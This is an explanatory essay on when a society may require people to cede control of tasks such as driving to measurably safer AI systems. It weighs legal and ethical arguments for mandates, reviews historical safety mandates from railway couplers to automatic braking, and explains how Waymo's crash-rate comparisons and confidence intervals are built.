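# When it is legitimate to remove human control once AI is measurably safer

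## What removing human control means, and the basic argument for it

Machines now do some tasks with less harm than people do. This raises the ethical and legal question of whether a society may require people to leave such tasks to AI systems. Philosophers and lawyers have examined this question in most depth for driving, but it also arises for pilots, doctors, judges and soldiers.

Waymo has offered the public driverless rides in Phoenix, Arizona, since 2020. By its own count, its cars there had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, compared with 1.95 for human drivers on comparable streets. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, also found a large gap in the city. An essay in The Conversation proposes banning human drivers from public roads once driverless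 cars are safe enough, giving people who love driving designated places for it, and perhaps setting driverless taxi fares by ability to pay. If the gap proved real and lasting and Phoenix adopted such a ban, even a careful driver with thirty years' experience and no crashes could no longer drive herself to work.

Some politicians want to require human control. Sameer Kanal, a city councillor in Portland, Oregon, would like the city's code to say that "all vehicles require a human driver", according to OPB's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026).

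### Degrees of control

Human control is a person's power to make a decision or to change what a machine does, in time to affect the outcome. Someone who can switch a machine off an hour after it has acted has authority over the machine but had no control over that act. An override is the narrower power to reject or reverse one particular decision of an automated system. There are several arrangements between full control and none, and people who argue about "keeping a human in charge" often don't say which one they mean.

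In the mildest arrangement, the machine advises and a person acts. Software for reading mammograms marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist decides what they are. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and on most aircraft the pilot flies the manoeuvre.

Advice can turn into command, though. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by Germany's transport minister, contrasted a car that warns a tired driver with one that will not start until the driver has taken a break, and a care robot that lays out a patient's pills with one that forces the patient to take them. It concluded that the person must keep the decision in both cases. That conclusion seems too quick in the driver's case, because a tired driver endangers people who never agreed to the risk, while a patient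 who skips pills mostly endangers himself.

At the next step, the machine acts and a person can override it. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise can do much of the steering and braking, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over. Many F-16 fighters have a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, and the pilot can cancel the manoeuvre.

A system can also allow human override only in specified cases. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and normally keep the aircraft within fixed limits. If a pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the aircraft pitches up as sharply as the limits allow, without stalling. Pilots can normally exceed those limits only after certain faults have disabled the protections.

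*Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes Waymo's cars as making the driving decisions while people monitor from a distance, and reports that by 2023 the cars sent only 0.3 requests for remote help per thousand miles. A remote worker can help a car get past a blocked street but can do little about a swerve half a second before a crash, so humans have no control over the swerve.

The most extreme arrangement excludes people from the decision altogether. An implanted defibrillator detects a lethal heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds. The patient may already be unconscious, and no doctor takes part. The defibrillator's program and the Airbus limits are simple compared with current AI, but both show how a designer can divide power between a person and a machine.

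These degrees apply to individual decisions, so one machine can involve several of them. A Waymo passenger chooses the destination but has no say over the braking. The usual engineering scale for cars does not capture this because it measures what the car can do. SAE International, a standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). Waymo's cars are at Level 4, which means they do all the driving under certain conditions. A Level 4 car could have a steering wheel that its owner is free to grab, or no wheel, and somebody has to choose between the two designs.

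### Whose control it is

Taking away someone's control over something she does herself, such as driving, calls for a different justification than taking away her power over what happens to someone else. A doctor loses that power if she must follow an AI's diagnosis, and so does a judge who must follow an AI's decision on bail.

The driver can complain that the state has taken away part of her autonomy, meaning her standing and ability to run her own life by her own decisions. The doctor has at most a weak complaint of this kind, because nobody has a personal right to diagnose strangers. Doctors hold that power for the sake of patients, and if patients did better without it, the doctor's attachment to it would matter little. The patient or the defendant has the serious complaint, since they may want a decision from a human who can listen and answer for the result, which some laws already guarantee.

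The distinction is not perfectly clear. Driving is the driver's own activity, but it also creates third-party risk, which is the risk of harm to people who did not agree to the activity. A patient who turns down treatment that an AI recommends is making a decision about his own body, regardless of what role the doctor keeps.

### Three questions that people run together

There are three separate questions about the AI system: whether a society may allow it, whether a person ought to use it, and whether the state may compel its use. Answering yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

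The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard write, in an abstract that appears in Monash University's *Safety assurance system for automated vehicles*, that selling driverless cars is unethical until they are safer than human drivers, and that human driving should be illegal once driverless cars are safer for third parties. Taken literally, this leaves no period in which people may choose, because driverless cars would go from being wrong to sell to being the only cars anyone may use as soon as they became safer.

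The German Commission treated permitting automated driving and requiring it as separate questions. It would license automated driving only if the technology promised less harm than human drivers cause. It accepted that introducing such systems "may be socially and ethically mandated" where they can prevent harm. But it called a legal obligation to use them ethically questionable if it meant submission to technological imperatives, and it held that a general gain in safety alone could not justify compulsion. It reached this view while considering a future in which the machines prove superior. One of its members, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, recalled in Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that engineers had told the Commission driving becomes less safe when humans intervene. Lütge still held that people have a basic right to switch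 the automation off.

A moral duty lies between permission and compulsion. Dakota Digital Academy's *a duty to use autonomous vehicles* makes the point that a duty needs more support than a permission does, because failing in a duty is automatically wrong, while a permitted act may be one of many acceptable ones. Bhargava and Berkey (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, give four conditions under which driving oneself would become wrong:

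- Autonomous vehicles are as easy to get as ordinary ones.
- They cost about the same.
- They serve people's purposes about as well.
- They impose less risk of death and injury on others.

Bhargava and Berkey make a separate argument about the state, defending a ban on making, selling and buying new ordinary cars. The ban need not stop people from driving cars they already own. Their argument concerns only Level 5 vehicles, which IIHS notes do not yet exist. So a Phoenix resident who can hail a Waymo but cannot buy a car that will drive her everywhere is not yet in the situation their argument describes.

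A moral duty does not always justify a law. Most people think they ought to keep a promise to visit a sick friend, but hardly anyone wants a court to enforce it. A law can also be reasonable where no individual had a duty beforehand, as with the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Self-driving cars may be a similar case. In Verdict's *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?*, the law professor Michael Dorf observes that two self-driving cars about to collide can coordinate their manoeuvres in nanoseconds, which a car with a human driver cannot do. This part of the safety gain appears only once many people have switched, so a law requiring everyone to switch could achieve it, while one person switching alone would achieve little of it.

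### Mandates and legitimacy

A mandate is a legal requirement to let the AI decide. Legislators can write it as a duty to use the system or as a ban on the human alternative.

No jurisdiction appears to ban a human activity because AI does it more safely. IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of US state rules as of July 2026, lists no ban on human driving. It shows that New York, Massachusetts and several other states still require a licensed driver inside an automated vehicle.

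Politics probably explains part of this. About 92 percent of American households have a motor vehicle, and *Regulating Robotaxis* (Smith and Wansley, 2026) argues that regulators can expect less resistance when they burden a few fleet owners than when they burden tens of millions of car owners.

People can also lose control without a mandate. Smith and Wansley consider a future in which robotaxis, driverless cars for hire, put other ways of travelling out of business. Travellers would have no legal duty to use a robotaxi, but they would have no alternative. The German Commission treated such "practical" inescapability as questionable on the same grounds as a legal duty. That seems right as far as the traveller's options go, but accountability differs. A legislature has to defend a mandate it passes, whereas an option can disappear from a market without anyone having decided to remove it.

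A rule is legitimate if those who impose it have the right to do so, and good effects alone do not give them that right. If a carmaker sent out a software update that disabled the steering wheel in every car it had sold, the update might save as many lives as a statute with the same effect, but the company would still have had no right to send it. Elected legislatures have more authority than carmakers, but their authority also has limits, and much of the dispute over mandates is about where those limits lie.

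### The argument for a mandate

Put plainly, the argument runs as follows.

1. At a given task, the AI causes less harm than people do.
2. Giving a person the power to override the AI does not reduce the harm further.
3. The harm prevented is of a kind that the state may prevent by force.
4. The loss of autonomy does not outweigh the harm prevented.
5. The law shares the burdens fairly.
6. Society can correct the step if it proves wrong.

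Therefore the state may require that the AI decide, and may remove human control over the task.

The full conclusion needs all six premises, so the argument is less certain than any one of them looks. If each premise had a 90 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six are true would be only about 53 percent. The premises are surely not independent, and nobody has good numbers for most of them. But strong evidence for one premise does little to support the others, so each has to be tested separately, with a different kind of evidence.

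The first premise, that an AI system is measurably safer, is empirical. It means that data show the system causes less harm than people do at the same task in comparable conditions. Any such finding depends on the benchmark, which is the human rate of harm used for comparison. It also holds only within the system's operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks that the system was built for and that its safety record covers. For example, Waymo's Phoenix figures come from a taxi service, and their human benchmark excludes freeways, so a law covering all driving in Arizona would apply to much driving that the figures don't cover.

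The override premise fails if a person with an override does better than the machine alone. The state might then still impose a weaker mandate, which would require everyone to use the machine but let them override it. Many people who say they oppose mandates may oppose only those that remove the override.

The premises about force and autonomy play different roles in the argument, though they look similar. John Stuart Mill's harm principle holds that the state may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. It rules out paternalism, which is interference with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good. For someone who accepts Mill's principle, the premise about force determines which harms count before any are weighed against autonomy.

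Mill's harm principle also limits which safety figures can justify coercion. A crash that kills only the driver who caused it counts towards total harm, but under Mill's principle it cannot help to justify coercing that driver. An advocate who relies on the principle therefore has to show that the AI reduces harm to other people by enough to justify coercion, and a figure for all injuries does not show this. Dorf observes this distinction in arguing for a ban, stressing that many of the gains would go to people in other vehicles.

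Whether burdens are shared fairly and mistakes can be corrected depends heavily on how legislators write the law. Even when a policy's total gain is large, its distributional effects (how gains, burdens and risks fall on different people) can be harsh. Smith and Wansley give the example of a disabled traveller who needs help boarding and loses out if private robotaxis replace public transit, which has stricter accessibility rules. OPB reports that Portland councillor Mitch Green wants hefty fees on robotaxi companies to help retrain drivers who lose their jobs. Subsidies and fees can offset much of this harm.

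Restoring human control is harder to legislate for. The German Commission worried that people who stop practising a skill, such as driving or surgery, eventually lose it, and a society that has lost a skill cannot restore human control by repealing a statute. The loss would matter most when one fault, attack or outage disables many copies of a system at once.

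## How earlier safety mandates took decisions from people

There is no AI mandate to study yet, so the closest evidence of how one would work comes from older safety rules. Some required companies to install a machine that did what workers had done by hand. Others required cars and trains to have devices that step in when a person makes a mistake, or specified what people had to wear. These rules differ considerably in how much lawmakers knew beforehand, who paid, and whether the person at the controls could refuse.

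### Railway couplers and brakes

American railways of the 1880s joined freight cars with a link and pin, which a worker guided into place while standing between the cars. Brakemen slowed the train by climbing along the tops of the moving cars and turning the brakes by hand. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that in 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died. Coupling accounted for 44 percent of the casualties.

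Lawmakers had good evidence by the standards of the period. The federal railway regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, had recently published its first accident statistics, and the remedies already worked. According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, railways began installing automatic couplers and air brakes after 1888 because the equipment raised productivity as well as safety. But in 1889 under 8 percent of rolling stock had automatic couplers, according to Webb's *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*.

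In March 1893, the U.S. Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, now known as the Safety Appliance Act. It gave railways that crossed state lines until 1 January 1898 to use cars that coupled automatically on impact and to equip each train with enough power brakes for the engineer to control its speed from the locomotive. Each violation carried a $100 penalty. The act also stopped employers from using one of their usual defences in court, that a worker hurt by illegal equipment had accepted the risk by staying in the job.

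The companies, which paid for the equipment, had fought regulation through the 1880s because of the cost, while the unions campaigned for it. By 1891 almost everyone involved wanted some action, partly because the states' rules conflicted. The commission granted extensions, and the companies did not fully comply until August 1900.

Coupling killed 310 trainmen in 1893 and 198 in 1908. The workforce grew from about 180,000 to 282,000 over the same years, so the death rate fell by roughly 59 percent. The law's contribution is hard to determine because about four-fifths of the fall had already happened by 1897, before the original deadline. The companies may have been preparing for the deadline or buying couplers they wanted anyway.

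Brakemen had judged when and how hard to brake each car. The act gave that decision to the engineer, not to a machine.

### The seat-belt interlock

From August 1973, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required all 1974-model cars to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. According to The Detroit Bureau, a car-industry news site, manufacturers had only six months to prepare.

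NHTSA had little evidence for the interlock rule. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one study that the agency had funded on the question before issuing the rule, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23 percent of trips in cars without any reminder, about 50 percent in cars with a buzzer and a warning light, and 56 percent in cars with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not significant, so the study gave little reason to prefer the more intrusive device. A third of the drivers in each group also said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car, so the agency had warning of how owners would react.

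On the road, the interlock at first worked better than the study had suggested. A 1975 survey in six urban areas found belts in use in 59 percent of 1974 cars, against 28 percent of 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer and light. NHTSA's count in 19 cities put the 1974 figure at about 67 percent. Use then fell as owners disconnected the device. In *Auto Seat Belts*, a hostile column, the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, who had got round the interlock in her own 1974 car, cites an insurance institute's finding that 41 percent of drivers of 1974 cars had done the same.

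People objected to the interlock partly because it stopped them from idling the engine or moving the car a few yards without a belt, which poses little danger. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet also reported public anger about the cost of mandated safety equipment. TIME's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement after a lot of angry mail.

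The final law did more than end the rule. *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), a White House memo to President Gerald Ford, listed a prohibition on both the interlock and the continuous buzzer. Ford signed the bill on 27 October 1974, about fourteen months after the rule took effect. In his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974), he still strongly recommended that all Americans wear their seat belts.

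NHTSA fell back on a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. When researchers tested this reminder on rental-car drivers at Phoenix airport in 1976, 13.1 percent wore belts, compared with 12.8 percent of drivers who had no reminder. Because the agency had rushed out an intrusive device, it lost the right to require a milder one that might have helped.

Americans later accepted a much more direct form of compulsion, which suggests that public hostility to a safety rule can fade within fifteen years. In a 1978 survey, the public preferred automatic protection, by two to one, to any policy that forced behaviour, and only a quarter of respondents said they wore belts all or most of the time. In 1984 the federal government offered to drop a planned requirement for automatic restraints if states covering two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear belts. Carmakers lobbied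 hard for such laws, and by 1992 belt laws covered 93 percent of the population.

### Motorcycle helmets

In the 1940s the neurosurgeon Hugh Cairns reported that helmets reduced head injuries among British army motorcyclists, but there was still little evidence about the effect of motorcycle helmet laws when Congress passed the Highway Safety Act of 1966. The act let the federal government withhold highway money from states that did not require helmets, and by 1975 all but three states required them for every rider. Riders bought the helmets and faced the fines, and many organised against the laws. Congress removed the financial penalty on states in 1976, and about half the states repealed or weakened their laws within a few years. By 2024 only 17 states and the District of Columbia still required all riders to wear helmets.

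Reversals of motorcycle helmet laws produced unusually good evidence because researchers could compare the same state with and without a law. A 1991 review of the research by the US General Accounting Office found that death rates were 20 to 40 percent lower under laws covering all riders.

In July 2000, Florida began letting riders aged 21 and over go without a helmet if they carried at least $10,000 of medical insurance. More people were taking up motorcycling, so a simple count of deaths would exaggerate the effect of the change. Kyrychenko and McCartt, in *Florida's Weakened Motorcycle Helmet Law* (2006), therefore measured deaths per thousand riders involved in crashes. The rate rose from 30.8 in 1998–99 to 38.8 in 2001–02, an increase of about a quarter.

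The evidence for helmet laws was much stronger after the repeals than when Congress pushed for the laws, but most states still did not bring them back. Many opponents accepted that helmets save lives but denied that the state should force adults to wear them. Better data about deaths does not answer that objection.

### Stability control and automatic train braking

Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line. NHTSA made it compulsory in 2007 after studies of cars already on the road, and estimated that it cut single-vehicle crashes by 34 percent for cars and 59 percent for sport utility vehicles. The agency put the cost at $111 for a car that already had anti-lock brakes. Manufacturers phased the system in over the 2009 to 2012 model years.

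Drivers barely reacted to the stability control mandate. The rule allowed an off switch, useful for getting out of deep snow, provided the system came back on at the next start. When stability control was only a recommended feature in the government's safety ratings, about 70 percent of vehicles had it, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, which left about 30 percent without it.

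Positive train control took far longer. The system tracks a train's position and speed, calculates its stopping distance, and applies the brakes if the engineer is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. US accident investigators had called for something like it since about 1970. Congress required it in October 2008, a month after a commuter-train engineer who had been texting ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, causing a collision that killed 25 people.

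Railways originally had until the end of 2015 to install the automatic braking system. They warned that they would have to stop carrying passengers and some hazardous freight if Congress held them to that deadline, and Congress gave them until 2018, with a possible two-year extension. They finished in December 2020, on about 57,500 miles of route. Engineers cannot simply cancel the automatic braking, though crews may disable the system under set procedures when it fails.

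The railways paid, many of the commuter lines with help from public money. The federal regulator estimated the cost at about twenty times the value of the safety benefits. The mandate passed because of one terrible crash and stayed in force despite failing a cost-benefit test. A cheaper device with better evidence has faced more difficulty.

### Automatic emergency braking and speed assistance

Automatic emergency braking detects that a car is about to hit something and applies the brakes if the driver has not, or brakes harder if the driver is braking too gently. In 2016 twenty manufacturers, which sold more than 99 percent of new light vehicles in the United States, promised to make a low-speed version standard. By 2022 about 90 percent of new vehicles had some form of it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that the technology halved front-to-rear crashes and cut pedestrian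 crashes by 25 to 27 percent.

But most deaths happen at higher speeds than the promise covered, so NHTSA issued a stricter standard in 2024, which most manufacturers must meet by September 2029. Cars must brake for other vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, and they must avoid collisions in a set of tests, some in the dark. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives a year for $354 million, or little more than $20 a vehicle. Manufacturers may not fit a switch whose sole purpose is to turn the system off, except for law enforcement, but another control, such as a towing mode, may turn it off as a side effect.

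Here the opposition came from the industry. John Bozzella, president of the carmakers' trade association, called NHTSA's refusal to make major changes "a disastrous decision" (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). He predicted that the rule would frustrate drivers and raise prices without making anyone much safer. The association sued in January 2025, and the court suspended the case a month later while the new administration reviewed the rule.

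On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed a two-year delay, to September 2031. NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, explains that 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency also asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency makes the change final. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and pointed out that the government was also speeding up approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking. The complaint has some force, although a driverless car's sensors and software are usually much more elaborate than an ordinary car's.

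The European Union made emergency braking compulsory sooner, as part of a larger package. The package also included lane-keeping, drowsiness detection and a system that prompts drivers who exceed the local limit to slow down, according to Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But Its Not Strong Enough Advocates Warn* (2023). The speed system became compulsory for new models in July 2022 and for all new cars two years later.

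A European carmaker can meet the speed requirement with a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or an automatic cut in power. The driver can always override the system by pressing the accelerator, and can switch it off until the next start. Drivers mostly complain about the beeping, especially when the car misreads a sign. Carsten and Tate, in *Intelligent Speed Adaptation* (2005), estimated that a stricter British system, which made it impossible to exceed the limit, would prevent 20 percent of injury accidents and 37 percent of fatal ones. European lawmakers gave up some of that benefit to leave the driver in charge.

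### Impaired-driving detection

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. It must work passively, so the driver does not have to blow into a tube. The technology could prevent many deaths. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes where at least one driver was over the legal alcohol limit, about 30 percent of all US road deaths, according to NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026).

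Unlike the railway couplers of 1893, the device did not exist when Congress required it, and it still does not. The law set a deadline of November 2024 for a rule and allowed an extension of up to three years. In February 2026 NHTSA reported that no product on sale could passively detect alcohol impairment accurately enough, and it gave no date for a rule. *Kill-Switch Update* (Fix, 2026), an opinion column opposed to the mandate, noted on 24 October that the agency still had not proposed one.

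The difficulty comes largely from the number of driving trips Americans make, about 227 billion a year. NHTSA warns that even a detector that is 99.9 percent accurate could make millions or tens of millions of errors annually. That looks like an underestimate, since one error per thousand trips would be about 227 million. NHTSA also cites an official estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If the detector caught nearly all of those and also stopped one sober trip in a thousand, almost two-thirds of the trips it stopped would be sober ones.

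It is also unclear what the car should do if it detects mid-trip that the driver is impaired, because stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash. States already order some convicted drunk drivers to use breath-test interlocks. These work well, but the 2021 law would test every driver, convicted or not, on every trip.

Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* responded to the many social media posts about it. The mandate has survived so far. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against cutting off its funding, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan That Could Stop You From Driving* (2026), and CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* describes a repeal bill still in committee. Nobody has had to live with the device yet, so the House vote is weak evidence that the public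 would accept it.

### Lift operators

Human control of lifts disappeared largely without a mandate. Early lifts needed an operator to work the controls, stop level with the floor and handle the doors. Push-button lifts existed by the 1890s, but big office buildings kept their operators for another half-century. Then control systems arrived that could manage a whole bank of lifts. A 1945 strike by building workers in New York, which left office staff unable to reach their floors, had given landlords another reason to buy these systems.

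James Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) examined some 270 occupations from the 1950 US census and found that only one, lift operator, had since vanished mainly because of automation. Building owners paid for the new lifts and saved on wages, while the operators lost their jobs. Passengers gave up very little control, since they still chose the floor and usually had a stop or alarm button.

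### The cases compared

| Measure | Evidence beforehand | Who had to comply | Could the person override it? | Who paid | Time to comply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail couplers and brakes (1893) | Good accident data, working devices | Railways | Hand brakes remained | Railways | About 7 years | Lasted |
| Seat-belt interlock (1973) | One discouraging trial | Carmakers | No, but many owners disconnected it | Car buyers | About 6 months | Repealed in 1974 |
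| Helmet laws (from 1966) | Modest | Riders | No | Riders | Varied by state | Most states repealed or weakened them |
| Stability control (2007) | Strong | Carmakers | Yes, until the next start | Car buyers | About 4 years | Lasted, with little protest |
| Positive train control (2008) | Clear safety case, poor value for money | Railways | Only under set procedures | Railways and public funds | 12 years | Lasted, after extensions |
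| Emergency braking (US, 2024) | Strong for existing systems | Carmakers | No dedicated off switch | Car buyers | 5 years, perhaps 7 | Delay proposed, lawsuit suspended |
| Speed assistance (EU, 2022) | Trials and modelling | Carmakers | Yes, at any time | Car buyers | 2 years from new models to all new cars | In force |
| Impaired-driving detection (US, 2021) | Large problem, no ready device | Carmakers | Not settled | Probably car buyers | No date | No proposed rule |
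| Automatic lifts | Long use in smaller buildings | Nobody | Stop or alarm button | Building owners | Decades | Operators disappeared |

### What helps a mandate survive

One plausible lesson is that people tolerate a device that acts only when a person fails. Most drivers go for years without noticing their stability control, while the seat-belt interlock stopped anyone from starting the car unbelted, even to move it across a driveway. Automatic couplers are an exception, since they work every time two railcars meet and nobody campaigned to bring back the link and pin. Impaired-driving detection is a more worrying exception, because how intrusive a device is depends on its accuracy as well as its purpose. It is meant to stop only dangerous drivers, but with realistic error rates it would also strand many sober ones.

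Mandates may also last longer when they regulate the maker instead of the user, though the evidence is mixed. Helmet laws fit this pattern, because riders had to obey them in person and fought them for decades. But seat-belt laws, which fine individuals, have lasted. The interlock rule applied to carmakers, but owners whose cars would not start did not care much whom it regulated, and it collapsed faster than any other mandate in the table. Regulating companies also brings in opponents with lawyers and lobbyists. Carmakers went to court over emergency braking, and railways won five extra years for train control.

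Whether a mandate protects people other than the user only partly explains whether it lasts. Couplers, train control and emergency braking protect others, while helmets and the interlock mainly protected the people who had to use them. But the mandates for seat belts and stability control have lasted too, although seat belts mainly protect the user and so, to a large extent, does stability control, whose clearest benefit is in single-vehicle crashes. Impaired-driving detection has one of the strongest claims to protect others, yet there is still no rule five years after Congress required it. Europe's speed assistance also protects pedestrians, but lawmakers still let drivers switch it off.

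It is impossible to say which of these features made the successful devices succeed, because there are so few cases and most of those devices share two or three of the features. A cruder rule, that a mandate lasts if the people under it hardly have to change what they do, fits about as well. Even that rule fails for seat-belt laws, although those came after years of publicity and improvements to the belts.

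### How far the precedents reach

A ban on human driving would do badly on two of the three tests. It would apply to every trip, not just to moments of failure, and it would burden drivers directly, even if legislators wrote it as a rule for manufacturers. Its advocates would have to justify it by how it protects other people.

The safety evidence for these mandates does not carry over easily to removing human control either. Nearly all of them require systems that correct a person's actions but leave that person doing the task. Stability control helps a driver who is still steering, positive train control stops a train that an engineer is still running, and collision-avoidance rules in aviation leave a pilot in the cockpit. Studies of these devices compare people who have the device with people who do not, so they cannot show that the machine would do better without the person.

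Only lift operators disappeared from the task altogether, and a lift moves up and down a closed shaft. Hardly any passengers wanted to operate a lift, whereas many people want to drive.

Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a US proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. The proposal would let manufacturers build cars that people cannot drive, but it would not require anyone to buy one or give up an ordinary car.

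## What counts as measurably safer

The argument for a mandate begins with a comparison of how safe machines and people are. Driving has by far the best data for this comparison, nearly all of it about Waymo. Other American operators of driverless cars publish little or nothing about how far their cars travel, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### How a comparison is built

Crash counts alone mean little, because a growing fleet can have more crashes even as it gets safer. Researchers therefore calculate crashes per distance driven, usually per million miles, and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers. The human rate comes from police crash records and official traffic estimates.

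A company's record lists every crash that one of its cars was in, so the human rate it is compared with has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo points out that in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's record with the 1.9 figure is an easy mistake, and it would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

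Crash reporting rules also differ for driverless cars and human drivers. Until June 2025, federal rules made operators of driverless cars report any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers only have to tell the police about crashes that cause injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those. According to a government estimate that Waymo uses, 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this by dividing the police-reported rate of human injury crashes by 0.68, the share that is reported, which raises the rate by about 47 percent.

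The human benchmark should reflect where a fleet drives, because crashes are more common on crowded streets. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If a fleet does 80 percent of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, its benchmark should be 5.2. Waymo adjusts its benchmarks in this way, using a map of where its cars drive. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. This probably makes Waymo look less safe than it is, since a taxi service does a lot of its driving late at night, when people crash more.

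Finally, a low count may be luck. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. For rare, independent events such as crashes, statisticians calculate it from the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k events when m are expected is e^(−m) × m^k / k!.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 182 injury crashes, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,023 human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human benchmark is adjusted upward for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, it would be about 2.56, and the reduction would still be 74 percent.

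Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, a reduction of 95 percent. This implies that its cars had three such crashes, compared with an expected 58.

Three is a very small number, so it is worth working out what chance could have done. The upper limit of the interval is the expected count m at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

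e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025, which gives m = 8.77.

The lower limit is the expected count at which three or more crashes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2) = 0.025, which gives m = 0.62.

Dividing both limits by 58 gives a ratio between 0.011 and 0.15, so the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85 and 99 percent, a very large gain even at the low end.

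However, the interval accounts only for chance. It is calculated as if the 58 were exact and the count of three complete, and the count may not be complete. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" until then. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from June 2026 in which a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's Phoenix figures allow for only one serious crash, and a death in Tempe in 2025 already accounts for it, so the Scottsdale crash appears to be missing. Even if three such cases were missing, the count would be six and the upper limit 13.1, and serious crashes would still be at least 77 percent below the human benchmark.

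Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. This suggests that the 0.67 figure overstates how often Waymo's cars would crash if every car drove itself, because many of the drivers who now run into them would no longer be driving.

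Crash counts also leave out some harm. A driverless car that blocks an ambulance may cause a death without hitting anyone. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete.

### The insurance institute's study

Waymo produces those figures itself, so a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is a useful check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers 2021 to 2024 and adjusts for under-reporting by lowering the driverless count instead of raising the human one.

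The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records from all operators and removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they read the operator's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent.

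Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million. The ratio is 0.32, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.40, so Waymo's cars had these crashes 68 percent less often. Most of the human driving was in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the reduction only to 67 percent.

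Judging crash reports by hand is subjective, and the companies write the reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test to the federal reports. It found 26.8 percent of a comparable set reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6 percent. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its cars would still crash about 61 percent less often than human drivers.

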